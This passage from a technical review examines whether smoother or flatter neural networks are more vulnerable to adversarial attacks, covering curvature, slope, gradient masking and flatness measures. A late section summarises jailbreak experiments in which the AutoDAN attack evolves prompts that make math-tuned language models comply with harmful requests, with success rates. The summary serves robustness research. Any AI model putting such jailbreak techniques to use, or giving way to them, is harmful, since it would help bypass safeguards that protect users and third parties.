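| Slope $g$ | Curvature $c$ | Rise in loss at $d = 0.1$ | Distance needed for a rise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.037 |

A curvature of 20 halves the distance the attacker needs on the gentle slope, but shortens it by only about 7 per cent on the steep one. A small Lipschitz constant $L$ in input space limits $c$ but not $g$, so the steep, straight loss in the third row is smoother than the gentle, curved one in the second, and much easier to attack.

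A real image can change in thousands of directions. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) extends the calculation to that case, assuming that the quadratic approximation holds. With $c$ as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input, the formula gives a lower and an upper bound on the length of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. The lower bound takes $g$ to be the full length of the gradient, and the upper bound takes it to be only the length of the gradient's component along the most curved direction. The bounds are equal if the gradient points exactly along that direction. In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the two directions was 0.43, where 1 is perfect and two random directions would score about 0.02. The loss therefore tends to curve most in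 roughly the direction of its gradient, which is bad for the defender.

The slope matters more relative to the curvature when the perturbation is smaller, because the slope term shrinks in proportion to $d$ and the curvature term in proportion to $d^2$. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give a robustness certificate that limits the rise in loss using curvature alone. The certificate leaves out the slope on the grounds that gradients vanish at a minimum of the training loss, but they vanish only on average. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives a counterexample with three identical training inputs, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of two thirds, and the three examples still have non-zero gradients, which cancel. Moving the input by 1 per cent then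 raises the loss on label 1 by more than 210 times what the certificate allows.

The omission also matters in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the features (the numbers that the last layer receives) in five CIFAR-10 ResNets. For a change of 0.1 per cent of the features' length, the median slope term was 10.6 times the certificate's curvature term. At 1 per cent the two were about equal. The ratios don't carry over directly to PGD, which changes pixels rather than features, but they make it hard to defend any forecast of vulnerability that uses curvature but ignores slope.

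### Linear models are perfectly smooth and easy to fool

The linear classifier described earlier, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, is the extreme case. Its score has no curvature, yet a change of 8/255 per pixel moves it by 0.96. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that changing each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each pixel separately, so the possible change in score grows with the number of pixels. Even if the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as images get larger, it still grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

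Goodfellow and colleagues tested the gradient-sign attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6 per cent on clean images and 99 per cent after a single step of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A step of that size changes the images a lot, but people can still read the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed that neural networks are fragile for the same reason. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easy to optimise. One example is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow's team saw a "fundamental tension" between models that are easy to train because they are linear and models that use nonlinearity to resist attack. This is an early version of the hypothesis that trainability makes networks vulnerable, and Pang and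 colleagues cite it in support of theirs.

Later evidence counts against the idea that ordinary networks are nearly linear at the scale of an attack. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and under the linear explanation an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay on different pieces, and that the path in the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The number of pieces alone doesn't settle the question, because their slopes may barely differ. Attack results from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are stronger evidence. On an ordinary ResNet-18, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, accuracy was 38.0 per cent under the one-step FGSM attack and 0.2 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. As with the searched networks, such a large gap between the two attacks is hard to reconcile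 with a nearly linear loss.

So ordinary networks are fragile without being very smooth. Smooth and fragile networks do exist beyond the linear case, however, and there is now a proof for a large family of them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks with random weights and smooth activation functions, which classify an input by the sign of a single output. The argument has three ingredients, each of which holds with high probability:

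- The output at the input $x$ is no larger than some constant $a$.
- The gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$.
- Within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$, the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$.

An attacker who follows the gradient for that distance therefore always has a slope of at least $2C/3$ and moves the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$ and so changes the output's sign. A more technical version of the argument shows that a single gradient step is enough. For typical inputs, the perturbation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the input, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. For a small colour image, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 1.8 per cent.

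The attack works in one step because the gradient hardly changes, which is the effect Pang and colleagues expect from smoothness. But smoothness would not help the attack without the lower limit on the slope. The theorem also covers only untrained networks, and training could make the slope steeper or gentler. It assumes a fixed depth, restricts how the layers' widths change, and excludes the ReLU.

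### Carrying smoothness from weights to inputs

Ease of training depends on how the loss varies with the weights, so the hypothesis needs a result that links this to how the loss varies with the inputs. Pang and colleagues offer Theorem 1, which turns a constant of $L$ for the weights into $L/\sqrt n$ for the inputs. As the previous section explained, their proof has two errors. They confuse a limit on the gradient's size with a limit on how fast it changes, and they reverse an inequality about normalised weights.

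The sound version of the argument gives the constant $L\|A\|^2$, where $A$ is the first layer's weight matrix. This is a much weaker guarantee than Theorem 1's. If $A$ has 64 rows, each normalised to length 1, then $\|A\|^2$ is between 1 and 64, so the guaranteed constant is between $L$ and $64L$. Theorem 1 gives about $L/55$ for a small colour image.

The repaired argument also needs a fully connected first layer, where every output has its own bias. The networks in the study begin with convolutions, which normally share one bias across all positions in the image, so most changes to an image have no equivalent change in the biases. In addition, the proof considers the loss on a single image, whereas training lowers an average over thousands. If the losses on two images have curvatures of 100 and −100 along some weight, their average has no curvature there, but an attacker who picks either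 image still faces a sharply curved loss. Even a correct theorem of this kind would limit only the curvature term.

A different bridge carries slopes instead of smoothness, and it holds up better. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$. The same backward signal therefore produces both the gradient for those weights and the gradient for the input, which gives

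$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

If a network fits every training example exactly under a squared-error loss, the average squared gradient of its output with respect to the weights equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of sharpness. At a flat minimum, the output's gradient with respect to the input must then also be small around the training inputs, unless the first layer's weights are large or the inputs are small. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on clothing images and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, using many learning rates and batch sizes, and found that the weight and input gradients were strongly correlated across the solutions.

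This undercuts how Pang and colleagues use their contour plots. The plots show that the loss is flat around the trained weights, and by Ma and Ying's inequality that flatness should make a network harder to attack, other things being equal. The protection may be slight, though, because the inequality measures slope by Euclidean length. By that measure, the fragile linear classifier has a slope of only about 0.55. It is fragile because changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 produces a total change of length about 1.7.

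In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that a larger learning rate leads training to solutions with lower expected curvature in input space. The result requires that the loss is twice differentiable, that training is stable and has nearly converged, and that a certain ratio of layer outputs to weights and slopes doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They use it to protect attributions (maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction), not the predictions themselves. Still, the result suggests that input smoothness depends partly on the training settings, which makes it harder to predict from the architecture alone.

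### Training networks to have low curvature

The most direct evidence on input curvature comes from experiments that deliberately lower it. A ReLU network's scores have zero curvature inside each linear piece and bend only where the pieces meet, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by comparing gradients at points a short distance apart. They found that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples considerably reduced the curvature of its loss.

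That could have been a side effect, so they tried lowering the curvature without any adversarial examples. They took ordinary trained networks and fine-tuned them for 20 epochs with an added penalty:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x + hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\|^2$$

Here $z$ is a direction built from the signs of the gradient, along which the loss tends to curve sharply, and $h$ sets the distance between the two points. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255.

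| Network and test | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

The penalty gave most of the benefit of adversarial training. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1 per cent, and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients did no better than PGD, so the robustness seems to be real. If smoothness mainly helped attackers, these networks should have become easier to attack.

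Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised nonlinearity over the whole region open to the attacker. Their measure is the largest error that a straight-line forecast of the loss makes within the limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{T}\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

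The loss can then change by at most $|\delta^T\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma$, a slope term plus a nonlinearity term, and the method penalises both. On CIFAR-10, under the strongest attack tested, it kept 52.8 per cent accuracy, against 49.8 for adversarial training on the same WideResNet. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it kept 47.0 per cent against 39.7. At 16/255, both methods kept about 6 per cent, and the network trained for linearity was much less accurate on clean images.

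These experiments don't isolate curvature, because lowering the curvature of the loss tends to lower its slope too. A network can shrink the difference between two gradients by shrinking both of them. Qin and colleagues also prove a more specific connection for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

$$|\delta^{T}\nabla\ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,(\gamma + e)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the right class and $e$ is the error from treating the network's scores as linear near $x$. The reason is that cross-entropy is itself a curved function of the scores. It is steep when the right class looks unlikely and levels off as $p$ approaches 1. A perturbation that moves the scores a long way must therefore also change the slope of the loss.

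The linear classifier illustrates this. Its loss is curved even though its score is not. If the classifier is undecided between two classes at first, the shift of 0.96 raises the loss by about 0.59, with 0.48 coming from the slope and 0.11 from the curvature. Making the weights 100 times smaller divides the slope's contribution by 100 and the curvature's by about 10,000. Training this classifier for low curvature would therefore make it robust, but mostly by reducing the slope.

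A claim about smoothness must therefore specify what is smooth. A network with smooth scores can still be arbitrarily fragile. But when both the cross-entropy loss and the scores are nearly linear across the whole attack region, the slope cannot be very steep for an image that the network classifies with reasonable confidence. The experiments concern the loss, so they are evidence against the claim that a smoother loss creates vulnerability. They don't show how much of the protection comes from lower curvature and how much from gentler slopes.

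Recent studies mostly find the same association. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) replaces the usual training loss with a quadratic upper bound on it, and reports flatter losses around the inputs, smaller leading eigenvalues and better robustness. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) studies a different kind of curvature, which is how much the path of a network's internal representations bends as an image changes gradually. Adversarial training reduced this bending strongly in a ResNet50 but not significantly in AlexNet, a smaller and older network that may gain less from such training.

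In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) come closest to varying curvature directly. They built activation functions in three shapes, with a maximum curvature they could set anywhere from 1 to 50, and trained networks adversarially with each. They then measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with input perturbations limited to 8/255. Robust accuracy rose with maximum curvature, peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10, and then fell. Below a curvature of 15, the results for the three shapes nearly coincided, which suggests that curvature mattered more than shape. The peak fell in the same range for two architectures, both CIFAR datasets and three methods of adversarial training.

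On this evidence, the smoothest network is not the most robust. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network whose activations have too little curvature cannot represent a complicated enough function. Adversarial training is so computationally demanding that they ran each setting only once, so the exact edges of the range are uncertain. They measured the resulting curvature of the loss only in weight space, so it is unclear whether the loss in input space followed the same pattern.

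### How gradient masking can imitate a link

A rough loss is one way to mask gradients, so that an attack misses damaging perturbations that exist. Compare two losses along a single direction, with the attacker limited to a distance of 0.1:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(d) = 5d, \qquad \ell_{\text{rough}}(d) = 5d + 0.1\sin(100d)$$

The smooth loss rises by at most 0.5, and the rough one by at most about 0.51, at a distance of 0.084. But an attacker who climbs the rough loss in very small steps gets stuck on the first ripple, at a distance of 0.021, where the loss has risen by only 0.19. This attack makes the smooth loss look more than twice as dangerous, even though the worst perturbation raises both losses by nearly the same amount.

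Real networks can learn this kind of roughness. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, varying the number of PGD steps used to make the training examples. With one or two steps, the nonlinearity measure $\gamma$ was around 10, and accuracy under a strong attack was zero. With four or more, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46 per cent. Training with the shorter attack had lowered the training loss by making the loss surface too jagged for one or two steps to find adversarial examples, rather than by making the network robust. When Qin and colleagues instead penalised nonlinearity alone, also with a two-step search, the loss stayed smooth and accuracy under the strong attack was 44.5 per cent.

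A study that ranks networks by smoothness and attacks them only briefly can conclude that smooth networks are more vulnerable when their adversarial examples are just easier to find. If the rough networks lose their advantage under a stronger attack, such as one with more steps, random restarts or no need for gradients, then the advantage came from gradient masking, where a rough loss hides adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks.

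In one case reported by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a smoother loss made adversarial examples both rarer and easier to find. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, their ResNet-18 kept 61.0 per cent accuracy under the one-step attack and 56.9 per cent under 20 steps of PGD, again with perturbations limited to 4/255. The single step found nearly all the adversarial examples that the longer attack found, whereas on the original network it missed a large share. Skipping the other 19 steps saves little compute for an attacker with full access to the network, so it matters mainly when queries are expensive or limited.

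On the CIFAR datasets, Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked networks found by architecture search. Like the original ResNet-18, these networks lost most of the accuracy they had kept under a one-step attack when the attack took ten steps. Measuring the length of the input gradient on the attacked images would be a simple way to test whether a steeper loss makes the networks vulnerable.

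## Are models in flatter regions of weight space more robust?

Ma and Ying's inequality suggests that the output of a model at a flat minimum should change less when its input changes slightly. But in Pang and colleagues' plots, the loss contours looked flatter for the searched networks, which were easier to attack. Other studies have linked flatness to both higher and lower robustness, partly because they measure flatness differently. Some measures can change fiftyfold while the model's predictions stay the same.

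### Measuring sharpness

The most direct measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a small change to the weights can cause:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\; F(w+v) - F(w)$$

Here $v$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. Researchers approximate the maximum with a few steps of gradient ascent, much as PGD searches for a damaging change to an image. At a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, the result is roughly $\rho^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Another common measure is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, which describes the average rise in loss under random weight changes.

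Both measures depend on the scale of the weights. In the network $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, for example, multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. Suppose both weights start at 1 and the network exactly fits a single example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, with the loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. The rescaling raises the Hessian trace, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, from 2 to about 100. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst rise in loss goes from about 0.01 to 0.5. The network is now roughly 50 times sharper by both measures, although its function and adversarial examples are the same.

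Larger ReLU networks have the same problem. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that rescaling the weights can change the curvature arbitrarily. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proposes a remedy called relative flatness, which combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights. In the example, multiplying the curvature along each weight by the square of that weight gives 1 both before and after the rescaling.

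The simplified version of relative flatness that researchers use in practice is also flawed, because it can change when the network's predictions don't. Classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which ignores any amount added equally to all the scores. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but Opazo shows that it can make the simplified measure arbitrarily large. Even setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention, doubles the measure on average. In five normally trained ResNets, the distortion was only 10 to 12 per cent at first and shrank during training, so the practical effect may be small. Subtracting the average of the class weights from each class's weights removes the distortion.

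### From weight changes to input changes

Walter and colleagues derive a formula for relative flatness in the layer that turns a network's final features into class scores. They call the quantity relative sharpness, since higher values mean a sharper loss. For a single input $x$ and the cross-entropy loss, it is

$$S = \|W\|^2\,\|h(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $W$ holds the layer's weights, $h(x)$ is the list of features and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$. The first factor corrects for the scale of the weights, and the rest is the trace of the Hessian. The sum depends only on the model's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when the model gives one class a probability of 99 per cent.

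The analysis concentrates on this layer because the other layers of a ReLU network add no curvature of their own, so their curvature comes from the output. The argument doesn't cover transformers, whose attention mechanism can add more curvature.

To connect weights with inputs, suppose that the features move at most $B$ times as far as the input does, and that $h(x)$ has length at least $r$. An input change of length $\delta$ then gives new features

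$$h(x') = h(x) + \Delta A\,h(x), \qquad \Delta \le B\delta/r$$

where $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Multiplying by the weights gives $W h(x') = (W + \Delta WA)\,h(x)$. Changing the input therefore has exactly the same effect on the class scores as changing the last layer's weights by a proportion $\Delta$. If the loss is flat under weight changes of that size, it must also be flat under the input change. For a model with $k$ classes and $m$ features, the resulting limit on the rise in loss is

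$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2}S + \frac{\Delta^3}{24}\,kmB^3$$

This limit leaves out the slope of the loss, which is the omission that Opazo's counterexample exploits. When Opazo used curvature alone in trained networks to calculate a safe radius for changes to the features, allowing the loss to rise by at most 0.1, the loss could rise by more than that inside the radius for 24 per cent of the pairs of model and image. A corrected limit is

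$$\|d\|\,\|g\| + \tfrac18 D^2\|d\|^2$$

where $d$ is the change in the features, $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to them, and $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. This version holds for features of any kind and isn't affected by the softmax problem. Turning it into a guarantee about images still requires a value for $B$, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

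The October 2025 preprint by Walter and colleagues also contains an algebra error. To find the largest safe input change, they solve a cubic equation after dividing it by the wrong coefficient, and conclude that the safe radius shrinks with the cube root of sharpness. With the correct coefficient, their limit gives a radius that shrinks with the square root of sharpness when sharpness is high.

Even without these errors, the guarantee would cover only a small neighbourhood of each input, however flat the model is, because the second term of the limit remains when $S$ is zero. For a ResNet-18 with 10 classes and 512 features, and $B=10$, the guarantee keeps the rise in loss below 0.1 only if the features change by at most 0.8 per cent of their length, even with $S=0$.

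### Confident mistakes lie in flat regions

A guarantee that holds only up to some distance doesn't prove that the model is vulnerable beyond it. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant, without retraining. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 leaves the highest score highest, so the model gives every image the same label. But it becomes much more confident, and $p_j(1-p_j)$ shrinks exponentially while $\|W\|^2$ grows only a hundredfold. A large enough constant can therefore make sharpness at a correctly classified image arbitrarily small while every adversarial example remains in place. This proves that flatness around the data does not guarantee robustness further away.

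PGD gives a very different impression. With perturbations of up to 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 0 per cent accuracy, while the same network with its last layer multiplied by 100 had 93 per cent. Yet all the adversarial examples found on the original network also fooled the rescaled one. PGD probably failed because the rescaled model's confidence is so close to 100 per cent that the computed gradient rounds to zero. This is another case of gradient masking, and it produced a strong correlation between flatness and apparent robustness across versions of a network that were all equally vulnerable.

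A related problem is that a successful attack can end in a flat region. Over ten PGD steps, relative sharpness at the altered image first rose, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. By the formula, sharpness peaks at the boundary between two classes, where the model is undecided, and falls once the model is confident of the wrong class. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a confident mistake can lie in as flat a region as a confident right answer. Walter and colleagues call the flat regions where the model is confidently wrong the "uncanny valley". They saw the same rise and fall in earlier layers of a WideResNet, and when attacking the language models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco with adversarial prompts.

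Sharpness at the original image is more informative. They used a weak attack to measure how far each image could move before its loss suddenly rose. Images in flatter regions could generally move further, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Flatness can therefore help identify which images are most fragile for a given network. But the sharpness calculation includes the model's confidence, and they don't report whether sharpness predicts fragility better than confidence alone.

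Comparisons between networks are harder. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a Hessian trace of about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary one, so it was slightly sharper. Yet its input images could be moved about 20 times as far before the loss rose sharply. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to the lower confidence of adversarially trained models. In work presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they concluded that flatness gives local but not global robustness. The rescaling experiment firmly establishes that flatness does not give global robustness, but the claim about local robustness also requires a limit on the slope.

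### Flatness during adversarial training

Adversarial training offers the best evidence that flatness and robustness go together. It often suffers from robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving against attacks on its training images but gets worse against attacks on new ones. In 2020, Wu, Xia and Wang introduced adversarial weight perturbation to reduce this problem. At each training step, the method makes adversarial examples, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on them, and calculates the update at the shifted weights. The model therefore learns weights that still resist attack when changed slightly.

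*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) compared many adversarially trained models, including some trained with weight perturbation. Flatness fell sharply during robust overfitting, and the more robust methods generally gave flatter models, with a correlation of 0.85. The association is strong, but the study measured both flatness and robustness using the loss on adversarial examples. Flatness was how little this loss rose when the weights changed, and robustness was how low it was on test images. The pattern may not hold for models whose *ordinary* loss is flat, such as the searched networks in the contour plots.

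Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine curvature with weight size in a single number:

$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$$

Here $W_k$ holds the weights of layer $k$, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$ is the trace of the Hessian for that layer. The formula comes from a bound on the robust generalisation gap, the difference between a model's robustness on training data and on new data. Imagine adding random noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ to each layer. The bound then contains two costs per layer:

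$$\frac{\|W_k\|^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2} + \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. More noise lowers the first cost, which penalises large weights, but raises the second, which penalises curvature. Choosing the best amount of noise for each layer gives the index, multiplied by $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. In the two-weight network above, the index is 2 before and after the rescaling. But it still depends on confidence. For examples that the model classifies correctly, multiplying the last layer by a large enough constant drives the index towards zero.

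Xu and Zhang set aside another term in the bound because, they argue, it tends to move with the others. The case for the index is therefore mainly experimental. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially for 200 epochs on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The index and the robust generalisation gap followed similar paths, especially during robust overfitting. However, both respond to the same changes in training, such as the cut in learning rate after 100 epochs, so their similarity over time is weaker evidence than a comparison across many separately trained models.

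Xu and Zhang also used the index to control training, adjusting the learning rate whenever the index passed a threshold. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the end of training was 53.0 per cent, compared with 46.4 for the standard schedule. Most of this gain came from avoiding the standard schedule's decline late in training. That schedule peaked at 53.0 per cent and the new one at 53.8, so stopping the standard training early would have captured nearly all of the benefit without the heavy computation needed to estimate the Hessian traces.

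Both studies are about how well the robustness from adversarial training carries over to new data, for models trained in different ways. A developer can't use them to tell whether an architecture that trains easily will be fragile without adversarial training.

### Cheaper training and sharper models

*No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more efficient training makes models easier to attack. Efficiency there mostly means using less data or reusing an existing model, so it differs from trainability.

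In the first experiment, they scored training images by how much each one helped a simple classifier that labels an image by its closest training examples. They then trained one model on a small set of the highest-scoring images and another on a larger set of the lowest-scoring ones (1,180 and 5,000 images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10). In the second experiment, they compared a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on a small dataset with one trained from scratch on a larger dataset.

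They chose the set sizes so that the two models in each pair had accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on test images. Any difference in vulnerability therefore can't come from one model being more accurate. All figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

They measured sharpness by searching for the weight change that most increased the loss on the test images, changing each group of weights by at most 0.001. They measured robustness by running 40 small PGD steps per image, with a limit of 8/255, and counting the steps at which the model still gave the right label. In the table, "costlier" means the model trained on more data, and "cheaper" means the one trained on selected data or fine-tuned from ImageNet. Swin is an attention-based image classifier, and PubFig83 contains photographs of 83 public figures. The other rows use a ResNet-18.

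| Comparison | Sharpness, costlier | Sharpness, cheaper | Steps withstood, costlier | Steps withstood, cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected data, CIFAR-10 | 0.0410 | 0.0591 | 3.85 | 1.33 |
| Selected data, CIFAR-10 (Swin) | 0.0170 | 0.0189 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Selected data, TinyImageNet | 0.0548 | 0.0600 | 20.89 | 10.46 |
| Selected data, PubFig83 | 0.1234 | 0.1475 | 2.34 | 1.30 |
| Pre-trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.0311 | 0.1332 | 3.58 | 1.00 |
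| Pre-trained, CIFAR-10 (Swin) | 0.0010 | 0.0373 | 3.22 | 0.11 |
| Pre-trained, TinyImageNet | 0.0511 | 0.1201 | 14.03 | 3.64 |
| Pre-trained, PubFig83 | 0.1349 | 0.2551 | 1.83 | 0.41 |

In all eight comparisons, the model that needed less training was sharper and withstood fewer attack steps. The robustness differences are mostly large compared with the variation between runs. The sharpness differences are less certain for selected data. In the first row, the gap is 0.018 and the standard deviation is about 0.014 for both models, so the gap could easily be chance. The pre-trained models were far sharper than their counterparts.

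The step count should be interpreted with some care. On CIFAR-10, the ResNets trained on selected data were only 48 per cent accurate before the attack, so about half of the images added little or nothing to the count. Both models were also very fragile. Even the one that took more steps to attack withstood fewer than 4 of 40. When PGD takes longer to succeed, the nearest adversarial example may be further away, or the gradient may just be a poor guide to it. Accuracy after the full attack would help to distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues do not report it.

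The sharpness measure has similar weaknesses. It caps the weight change at the same absolute size in every network, so it doesn't correct for the scale of the weights. It also mixes slope with curvature, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Training brings the average slope on the training data close to zero, but these models misclassify many test images, and their test loss can still have a considerable slope. Because the cap is so small, the slope may account for most of the measured rise in loss.

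### Jailbreaks and sharpness in language models

Liu and colleagues also examined language models that solve mathematical problems. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had conventional training after pretraining, with SimpleRL and PRIME. SimpleRL's developers applied reinforcement learning to a base model without first fine-tuning it on example answers. Liu and colleagues put PRIME in the same category, although its developers did fine-tune it on example answers first.

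They used AutoDAN to test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. AutoDAN keeps a population of candidate prompts and repeatedly mutates and recombines the most successful ones. The table gives the results for 520 harmful requests, along with sharpness on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The step counts are averages over successful attacks, and a success with one of the initial prompts counts as zero steps.

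| Model | Sharpness | Jailbreak success (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.06 | 91.9 | 4.32 |
| SimpleRL | 0.91 | 100.0 | 0.53 |
| PRIME | 0.56 | 99.0 | 0.41 |

SimpleRL and PRIME, the two models with cheaper training, were 9 to 15 times sharper than the Instruct model and somewhat easier to jailbreak, but the Instruct model was already highly vulnerable. At 32 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 98.1 per cent for the Instruct model and 100 per cent for SimpleRL. Most of the successful attacks on SimpleRL and PRIME needed little or no search, so a smoother or sharper loss could hardly have made the search easier. A simpler explanation is that these models had less training in refusing requests, which sharpness on mathematical text doesn't measure.

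The models also differed when the attacker changed the wording of mathematical problems. All three solved at least 98 per cent of the original problems, but the Instruct model scored 89.3 per cent on the reworded ones, while the other two scored about 82 per cent.

Two further tests changed the weights themselves, and sharpness is meant to measure sensitivity to such changes. After fine-tuning on film reviews, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks fell by about 1 point for the Instruct model, 6 for SimpleRL and 33 for PRIME. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced accuracy by 0.1, 2.1 and 5.9 points respectively. Instruct, the flat model, lost the least accuracy in both tests. But PRIME lost more than SimpleRL even though it was less sharp on GSM8K and about equally sharp on a second benchmark. These results can't establish that sharpness caused any of the vulnerabilities,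 because there were only three models and their developers trained them differently in several ways. Liu and colleagues likewise describe the results as a comparison of whole training pipelines.

### Why the two studies disagree

Pang and colleagues found that the more vulnerable networks looked flatter, whereas Liu and colleagues found them sharper. The two findings may be compatible because they come from different measurements. Pang's contour plots move the weights in random directions, while Liu's later study searches for the worst direction. If a network with 10 million weights had a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and zero in all the others, the average curvature along a random direction would be only 0.0001. A contour plot would look flat, but a search for the worst direction would find that the loss is sharp.

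Confidence could add to the disagreement. Suppose a two-class model gets an image wrong, with the wrong class's score ahead by 2. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten increases the lead to 20, so the model makes the same mistake with more confidence. Relative sharpness falls by a factor of about 500,000. But the slope of the loss with respect to the earlier layers' weights becomes about 11 times steeper, so a small weight change raises the test loss more. A more confident model can therefore look flatter on one measure and sharper on the other. Liu and colleagues found that most of their lower-compute models were more overconfident. Measuring both kinds of sharpness after adjusting the models to equal average confidence would test how much of the disagreement confidence explains.

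The two models also differed in how much data they were trained on. The high-value set for CIFAR-10 was less than a quarter the size of the low-value set. Since both models trained for 300 epochs, the one trained on the smaller set also received about 3,000 weight updates instead of 12,000. Additional experiments suggest that the size of the training set matters a good deal. A ResNet-18 trained on 20,000 high-value images withstood 10.0 PGD steps, one trained on 40,000 withstood 17.6, and one trained on the full set of 49,000 withstood 18.6. Sharpness fell from 0.031 to 0.027 and then 0.025 as the set grew. On PubFig83, however, a model trained on 3,000 high-value images was flatter than one trained on the full dataset (0.130 against 0.155) but withstood fewer steps (1.3 against 3.3).

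*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared selected and random sets of equal size and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about data selection. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that data selection can affect security, but don't discuss the conflict. For each training image, Ramesh and colleagues measured the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels and averaged it over training. They trained new models on the images with the lowest averages, which they considered the easiest. The table shows percentage accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for models without adversarial training.

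| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.6 | 46.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| 20% | 54.5 | 51.7 | 29.3 | 34.4 |
| 40% | 49.8 | 52.1 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
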